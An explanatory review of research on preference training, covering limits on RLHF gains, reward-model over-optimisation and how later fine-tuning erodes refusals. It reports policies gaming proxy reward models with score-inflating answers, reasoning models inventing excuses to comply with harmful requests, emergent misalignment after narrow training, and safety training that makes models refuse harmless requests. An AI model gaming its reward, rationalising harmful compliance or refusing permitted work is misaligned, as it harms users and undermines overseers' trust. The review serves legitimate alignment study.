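√min(log M, K)

A simplified model of preference training assumes a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The dataset consists of M pairs of answers, picked without knowing their rewards or which answers would suit the prompt. The starting policy also chooses among suitable answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The gain from training, Δ, is the amount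 by which the trained policy's average reward exceeds μ, and it is limited by the smaller of log M and K.

**The limit from KL divergence.** For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, a standard inequality states that:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the starting policy's, and let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side is then tΔ, and the KL divergence is at most K. Rewards under the starting policy follow the normal distribution, for which the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

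Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right side smallest. That value is √(2K)/σ, and the result is:

Δ ≤ σ√(2K)

**The limit from the data.** M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than always picking the best suitable answer in the dataset, or an unjudged answer if all of those are below average. Call the resulting gain Z. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, which leads to:

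E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Since t × E[Z] is never more than log E[exp(tZ)], taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

Δ ≤ E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Choosing the best t again and combining the two limits completes the proof:

Δ ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The logarithm appears because finding a better answer gets harder as the best one so far improves. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9.

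Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this limit. If the dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, the labels give a complete ranking of those answers. For example, ten thousand comparisons are enough to rank 141 answers. When M and K are large, a policy that uses the ranking can achieve a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, though it may take more comparisons before the law holds.

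The proof implies that developers should let K grow with log M. A smaller K would leave some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one can't raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes. If 1% of answers suit a typical prompt, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 9.9 for a million, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

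The theory can explain a plateau as optimisation increases, but not a reversal. Its proxy scores each answer with the best estimate of that answer's reward that the data allow, and optimising further against such a proxy never lowers average gold reward. For average gold reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a consistent direction.

The assumption of independent rewards is also strong. It implies that a judgement about one answer gives no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model learns general patterns and applies them to text that nobody has compared. A real policy could therefore exceed the limit from the data, and experiments would have to test whether the law describes actual reward models.

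### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the voting site LMArena, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers applied best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers by exp(score/β), which imitates the theoretical result of training with a KL penalty.

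They then compared four formulas for how the peak depends on M. The table gives each formula's R², the share of the variation it explains, for four of the ten combinations they tested.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
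| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

R² for the square-root-log formula ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 across the ten combinations. About a third of the labels in the noisy runs differed from the noiseless ones, but the trend remained.

The law implies severe diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the data to 600,000 adds less than 3%. Because √log M keeps growing as long as M does, the law predicts no plateau, but a developer paying for labels might not be able to distinguish such slow growth from one.

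The experiment can't establish that the square root belongs in the formula. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, and almost as well in every other case. With noiseless labels, a statistical test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but showed no reliable difference for the smallest. The formulas are hard to tell apart over this range because each fit had a free starting level and slope. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then at 13,400 comparisons, halfway on a logarithmic scale, the square-root-log curve has completed 54% of the rise and the log curve 50%. Much more data would separate them more clearly, since another 500-fold increase would add as much as the first under the log formula but only 77% as much under the square-root-log formula.

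The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. The proxies learned from 600 comparisons at a time, so the smallest dataset gave them only one training step. Low scores with small datasets may partly reflect too little training.

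Nobody has yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy. Both methods in the experiment choose among answers that the starting model wrote. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards answers that the starting model would almost never write, where a proxy is least reliable. The researchers also used gold reward to find each peak, which a developer can't do.

### More samples, larger policies and more prompts

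Studies that do train policies also find diminishing returns. For *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from general preference data and from maths and programming answers marked right or wrong. The team measured progress mainly on reasoning tests.

Generating more answers to each prompt during PPO improved the 9-billion-parameter policy, but most of the benefit came by the fourth answer. The table gives average scores on five tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge.

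| | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Four answers per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Sixteen answers per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

On AlignBench, a test of general preferences in Chinese, using sixteen answers per prompt gave clearly worse results than using fewer, and the smaller reward model produced the better policy. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

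Larger policies gained less from PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it improved the 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4 points on three reasoning tests, but the 200-billion-parameter one by only 1.9. Hou and colleagues see this as a worrying sign for the method. But some of the difference may come from measuring gains in points. The smaller policy began with an average of 32%, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. A larger policy that began at 71% would remove the same share of its errors with a gain of 1.9 points. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from the same proxy reward model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

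More prompts did not help either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for PPO and found that test scores improved quickly at first, then hardly at all. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

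These prompts had no human labels. A reward model scored the policy's answer to each against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. The answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score.

They responded by keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts and training on programming and maths first. The combination beat ordinary PPO by 1.1 to 1.4 points on their automatic tests and by 3.2 points in human evaluations of the larger model. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead made performance worse.

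The researchers selected the lowest-scoring prompts first, so each increase in the share added higher-scoring prompts, which were the most likely to reward bad answers. Because the experiment changed the quality of the prompts along with their number, it doesn't show that extra prompts are harmful in themselves.

### Why a curve goes flat

Several different problems can produce the same flat line, and each calls for a different response.

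| Cause | Pattern that would reveal it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted signal | The reward model's score levels off, and judges can't choose between the policy's new answers | Different prompts, or judgements about other qualities |
| Inaccurate reward model | The reward model's score keeps rising while people's ratings stall or fall | A better reward model, or a program that checks the answer |
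| KL penalty | The reward model's score and the KL divergence both stop rising, and a smaller β restarts them | A smaller β, if people's ratings were still improving |
| No room left in the test | Scores are close to the maximum, while a harder test still shows progress | A harder test |

There is good evidence that inaccurate reward models cause some of the flattening. In the ByteDance experiments, performance on tasks where a program checked the answer kept improving throughout training. On tasks where a reward model compared the policy's answer with a known correct one, performance improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where the reward model had only a reference answer that another reward model had picked, performance peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell. The tasks also differed in subject matter, which may explain some of the gap.

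Hou and colleagues likewise found that the reward model's score rose steadily while test scores did not improve, and they suggest that errors in the reward model caused this. But another of their results points to a problem with the policy's training. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers raised scores on reasoning tests much more than PPO did with the same number of answers per prompt. The reward model could identify better answers than the policy had learned to write, so its scores still contained information that PPO had not used.

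Training can also weaken the reward signal. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance found that the policy's answers became steadily less varied. When the answers to a prompt are nearly identical, there is little difference for a reward model to score, even if better answers exist.

A KL penalty limits the gains by design, because even perfect training raises a better answer's probability only as far as the penalty's strength, β, allows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, which can prevent a reversal but doesn't raise the peak. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

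Gains can appear to level off because a test leaves no room for improvement. This is easiest to rule out by evaluating the same models on tests of different difficulty. The ByteDance team improved the larger model by 1.1 points on the original test and 1.4 on a harder version, so the easier test understated the gain only slightly. Disagreement between raters, which limits how accurate a reward model can be, can also flatten a win rate.

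### Do fresh comparisons restore the gains?

If the policy now produces answers that the reward model scores unreliably, the natural remedy is to collect comparisons of those answers and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this with crowdworkers in 2022, partly because their first reward models had been trained on too few high-quality answers.

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how much repeated rounds should help. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same in every round, the total gain is:

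k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The extra gain over a single round is b × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d and the fourth only 0.29 × b × d, so this remedy also has diminishing returns.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. After one round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive as long as each round restarted from the SFT model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

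Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, but it also gave the model four times as much data as one round. Using only the newest labels still worked much better than stopping after one round, so the fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

The results depended on which policy each round started from. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the policy from the previous round, early over-optimisation was hard to undo, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that was already over-optimised against an earlier one.

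Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a much larger benefit in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model matched a policy whose reward model was trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels and also judged the results.

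Besides using fresh answers, the team selected which pairs of answers to label. For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each estimated which of two would win. The team requested a label for the pair on which these estimates varied most. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have taught the model almost nothing, so the method selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead. The team also added a small constant to every reward signal, because performance collapsed partway through training without it.

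Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from a curve that they fitted to their win rates:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/c)^(−s)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and c and s are fitted constants. With any positive s, the formula approaches a win rate of 100% as n grows. Using it means assuming that neither method will plateau below 100%, so the projection can't be evidence that there is no plateau.

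Training on answers from the newest version of a model can improve its behaviour even without new human judgements. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs of answers labelled by one fixed reward model. They varied only how often they switched to the newest version of the model to generate the answers. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers in 27% of comparisons before this training, 53% after training on answers from the original model alone, and 83% after training with the switch made at every step.

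Updating every ten steps did almost as well, at 82%. On maths problems, where a program checked the answers, even updating every 100 steps was enough. That would matter to a developer who used human labellers, since people can't label new answers after every step.

Some of this advantage may come from the reward model rather than from the answers being new. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave ordinary DPO and a repeated version the same initial dataset, which a gold model had labelled. In the repeated version, a separate preference model learned from that dataset and then labelled the policy's new answers. The repeated version won more often, even though the preference model's labels added no information about the gold model's judgements.

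The separate model was better at judging new answers than the preferences implied by DPO's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy on the original pairs, replacing the simple labels with the separate model's estimate of how likely each answer was to win. This did about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time. So ordinary DPO had levelled off before using all the information in its labels.

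*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a further, theoretical reason for the advantage of fresh answers. It shows that a fixed dataset limits what a method can learn, whereas each improvement in the policy makes the next batch of its answers more informative. But *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a very low probability, so a developer may have to supply an example.

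The labels in these four experiments came from models or, for the maths problems, from a program, not from people. A gold model's judgements stay consistent however many it makes, whereas people may find it harder to choose between answers as the answers improve. It is still unknown how many rounds of new human comparisons would keep improving a policy.

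## What does later training do to behaviour learned from preferences?

Developers often keep training a model after preference training, and their customers may train it again for their own purposes. Most of this later training has a different aim, such as better maths, and doesn't reward the earlier behaviour. Researchers have mostly measured its effect on refusals of harmful requests. Models usually learn to refuse from both SFT and preference training, so a drop in refusals doesn't show which one's effect has weakened.

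### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on ordinary datasets with no harmful content. One of them, Llama-2-7b-Chat, had learned to refuse partly through RLHF on safety data. After one pass through each dataset, they gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating before and after training.

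| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | Not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. It was also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. (People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.)

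Newer models have the same problem. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on four harmless datasets in succession: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 36.7% of harmful requests, up from 2.1% before the training, and Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 44.2%, up from 3.2%. Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on maths, sentiment classification or code.

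The size of the loss depends on the model, the data and the settings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) started with a Llama 2 chat model that gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests. Training on dialogue summaries raised this to 23.4%, database queries to 15.4%, and school maths to only 3.3%. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B stayed below 3% in all three cases, but the researchers trained it with a learning rate a quarter as large, so it may not be any more resistant to the loss.

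### Does reinforcement learning on reasoning do less damage?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared SFT on worked examples of reasoning with reinforcement learning on checkable maths and coding problems. They tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training, and used a classifier to judge the answers. SFT raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves safety.

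The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was, because some of those models already refused few requests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 63% of the 1,000 requests in the largest set before further training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had learned to refuse, gives a fairer comparison. It gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the same requests before further training, 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and 27.5% or 50.3% after SFT, depending on the dataset. Reinforcement learning therefore did less damage than SFT on this set, and it made little difference on the four smaller sets. The two methods used different training data, which may explain part of the gap between them.

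Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with the formula for perfect training under a KL penalty. Suppose a model has several ways of answering a prompt, each with a chance of success g and a chance of being safe s. Training multiplies the probability of each by w = exp(g/β), so the average safety of the answers changes by:

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The formula takes the covariance and the average over the model's original answers. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But the formula treats each prompt separately. A harmful request has no correct maths answer to reward, so the theory predicts no change in how the model responds to it. In practice, training on maths problems changes parameters that the model also uses for harmful requests.

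*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports much larger losses, including in two models that had received only reinforcement learning. The starting models fulfilled under 5% of 313 harmful requests, whereas the reasoning versions fulfilled 60% to 95%. An AI judge rated the answers on a five-point scale with a threshold for harm of 2, so some may have been only mildly harmful. The two studies also used different models and test prompts. Together they show that reinforcement learning can preserve most refusals but doesn't always do so.

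The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But their reasoning about how to respond often included a made-up excuse for complying. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' card details might reason that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such excuses appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases in which a model complied.

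To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers took 102 examples and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until the model wrote a different one. They measured the effect on two directions in the model's activations, one associated with compliance and one with seeing a request as harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance reading by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness reading by 2.9, while the replacements changed neither by more than 0.2. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

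Neither study trained models on agent tasks, such as browsing the web or operating a computer. The nearest evidence is Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models. The released versions had safety scores similar to those of copies trained with SFT alone, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of any one later stage.

### The first few words of a refusal

One explanation for the loss is that safety training changes little beyond the start of an answer. In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers to harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two was far larger over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. Such openings prevent many harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful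 answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

RLHF can produce this pattern because it scores answers that the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely discourages one. SFT has a similar gap, since people don't naturally write examples that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. The order of preference training may affect how far into an answer its effects reach. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

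Training on harmless data can disturb those first tokens because a chat model also has stock openings for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task data often begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the start of the text, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates disrupt refusals too. The timing is consistent with this, since in training on the database queries the harmful-answer rate had reached 13.6% after ten steps and was 14.9% after more than 600.

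For a more direct test, the researchers modified SFT to hold the first five tokens near their original probabilities. The modified loss multiplies each token's gradient by:

2σ( β_t × [log π_aligned − log π] )

Here π_aligned is the probability the chat model gave the token before the new training, and π is its probability now. The weight starts at 1. Once training has multiplied a token's probability by 2.7, the weight drops to 0.24 if β_t is 2, but only to 0.95 if β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on dialogue summaries with these settings, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, compared with 23.4% after ordinary SFT.

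Another of their results weakens the support for this explanation. With β_t at 0.1 for every token, which gives the opening no special protection, the rate was still only 3.9%. The result was similar for database queries, at 3.3% against 3.2%. Extra protection for the first words was essential when the training data were harmful but made little difference when the data were harmless. Both versions of the modified training also began with ten steps at a lower learning rate, which may have helped because most of the damage normally occurs in those steps.

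### Updates that undo alignment

A second explanation is that a new task may require changing the same parts of the model that alignment changed. To look for this overlap, Bach and colleagues subtracted a chat model's parameters from those of its pretrained version, which gives the direction that would reverse its alignment. They then measured how closely each training example's gradient pointed in that direction, using the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the model they examined.

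Large gradients pointed slightly more towards reversal than moderate ones. In one component of Qwen2.5's last layer, the cosine similarity with the reversal direction was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean no relation. The clearest differences in Llama's last layer were equally small, and the middle layers of both models showed none. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

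Their comparison of training data is more persuasive. They trained Qwen2.5 on 3,000 Dolly examples, choosing those with either the largest or the most moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 2.1% to 18.4%, while the moderate-gradient examples raised it only to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version. The researchers took the idea from a theory of elasticity, which holds that aligned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour.

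The large-gradient examples shared a mismatch in format. They were mostly classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers, where the chat model would have written longer ones. This closely resembles the mismatch in opening words that Qi and colleagues describe, so the two explanations may partly describe the same process. The problem isn't limited to short answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm.

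The similarity between safety examples and later training data can also matter. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared models whose safety examples resembled the later training tasks with models whose examples did not. After the later training, the models with similar examples were consistently more harmful, by up to 10.3 percentage points. A developer who knows what customers will train a model to do could therefore choose safety examples that differ from those tasks.

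### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The third explanation concerns how far training moves the model's behaviour, whatever the direction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used SFT or GRPO to train dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or software tool use. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained with SFT.

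The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. This explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could test the idea more thoroughly. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in its activations 52% to 55%. (The best measure averaged over the original model's answers. The usual KL penalty, which averages over the trained model's answers, did almost as well, at 93%.)

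Reinforcement learning moves the model less than SFT does because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers, in their original proportions, gives 75% A and 25% B, with a KL divergence from the starting model of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on examples that always use wording B also makes the model always right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

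Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that the distance mattered more than the algorithm. They worked out which correct labels would move the small network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. To test whether reinforcement learning benefits from wrong answers, they trained a version only on the model's own correct answers, and it did as well as GRPO. SimPO, which used fixed pairs of right and wrong answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A later round of preference training on another model's answers could therefore also erode earlier behaviour.

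None of these benchmarks measured refusals, and there is reason to doubt that the rule applies to them. When Bach and colleagues added a KL penalty to later training, it barely helped. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled fell from 36.7% to 33.5% in Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 43.6% in Llama, and rose slightly in Qwen3. The penalty may have been too weak. A model that stays close to the original on maths or medical questions also won't necessarily stay close on harmful requests, which the training data don't contain.

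### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Later training can also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to the training task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained aligned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions that didn't involve code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

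In the two control conditions, the model trained on either secure code or insecure code presented as teaching material, and neither caused the effect. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, which depended on the context in which the model learned to write it.

Later experiments with other data produced high rates of misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The effect varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers.

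*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the clearest experiment on the cause. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that they associate with a persona, and removed them throughout the narrow training. The rate of misaligned answers was 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% with the same number of random directions removed, and zero with the persona directions removed. Adding the persona directions to the original model made it misaligned without further training. In this case, the narrow training seems to have activated a pattern that already existed in the model. Researchers still disagree about why such training generalises so widely, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

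That benchmark also distinguishes emergent misalignment, where a model may give a malicious answer to an innocent question, from loss of refusal, where a model does what the user asks even when the request is harmful. It compares each model with the same model before narrow training and with a copy trained on matching harmless data, which prevents researchers from blaming narrow training for faults the model already had.

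These experiments show that earlier alignment, including any preference training, doesn't reliably contain the effects of later training on a narrow dataset. They don't show that preference training causes the problem or makes it worse. The narrow training used example answers rather than preference pairs, and testing the role of preference training would require comparing models that differ only in whether they received it.

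### What protection costs

Several countermeasures preserve most of a model's refusals during training on harmless data, but some reduce performance on the new task or take more computing power. The table gives the harmful-answer rate without and with each countermeasure. The studies used different test requests and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

| Countermeasure | Later training | Harmful answers | Measured cost |
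|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the first five tokens | Llama 2 on dialogue summaries | 23.4%, 3.2% | Summary score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 |
| Constraint on the first five tokens | Llama 2 on school maths | 3.3%, 2.0% | Maths accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4% |
| Mixing in 500 safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca | 31.8%, 19.7% | Not measured |
| Selecting examples by gradient size | Qwen2.5 on four tasks | 36.7%, 10.2% | 51% more computation |
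| Keeping each task's updates at right angles to earlier ones | Qwen2.5 on four tasks | 36.7%, 16.5% | Task accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.7% |

Bach and colleagues' gradient method, from April 2026, needs no safety data. From each batch of training examples, it discards those with unusually high or low loss, then measures the gradient of each remaining example. It trains on the ones closest to the median, a fifth of the original batch. Qwen2.5's average accuracy across the four tasks was 60.9%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

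The method also reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama and from 16.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3. But some of the benefit came from training on less data. Training on a random fifth of the examples lowered Llama's rate to 31.9%, nearly half of the improvement. Selecting examples by gradient size mattered more in Qwen2.5, where random selection lowered the rate only to 31.1%. Capping the size of every gradient did no better than random selection there, so which examples the model learns from matters more than the size of the updates. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones preserved more refusals in all three models but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

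Adding safety examples to the new data is simpler, and a few can be enough. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and maths examples used to train one of their models. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and scored no worse on two reasoning tests. Adding more examples doesn't always help, though. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that 1,000 safety examples left GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmful-answer rate of 22.1%, slightly higher than with 500 and four times its original rate.

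Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem that tests of reasoning and harmful requests can miss. Yong and Bach drew their 50 examples from a set of 1,000 called STAR-1. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a reasoning model after further training on STAR-1 and found that it refused 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. Another safety method raised the figure to 41.2%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety training can weaken reasoning if the examples are poor or inconsistent. It found broad safety gains from using reinforcement learning instead.

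## Does more successful alignment degrade faster?

Later training can weaken a model's refusals, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that strongly aligned models lose them faster than weakly aligned ones. The paper describes language models as elastic, like a spring, because they show resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour under opposing training. The more alignment training the model has had, the faster it returns.

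If rebound applied to preference training, developers would face a trade-off, because better alignment would also be more fragile. The evidence that it does is weak. Ji and colleagues aligned all their models with SFT, and in the closest test of preference training, more of it made refusals last longer in most cases.

### The compression argument

A language model can compress text by giving shorter codes to texts to which it assigns higher probability. A text with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits. A model that fits a dataset better therefore also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to treat pretraining, alignment and later training as one task, compressing three datasets with a single model. The model's probability for each answer is the answer's average frequency across the three datasets, weighted by their sizes.

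Call the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the later data D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, which is a large number, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, which is a small one. With γ₁ and γ₂ as measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem is:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues take this to mean that later data worsen the model's fit to both earlier datasets, and worsen its fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the other.

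Suppose a model is trained on a million pretraining documents, then 10,000 alignment examples, then 100 later examples, so k is 100. If the later examples raise the average loss on the pretraining documents by 0.001, they should raise it on the alignment examples by about 0.1. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

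The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly and gives every example equal weight. It also assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that answer frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are much more common than the rest.

Even with these assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow. Before the later data arrive, a joint fit has the lowest possible total loss on D₁ and D₂. At a minimum, a very small change to the model leaves the total the same. If L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two datasets, then:

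|D₁| × dL₁ + |D₂| × dL₂ = 0, so dL₂ = −k × dL₁

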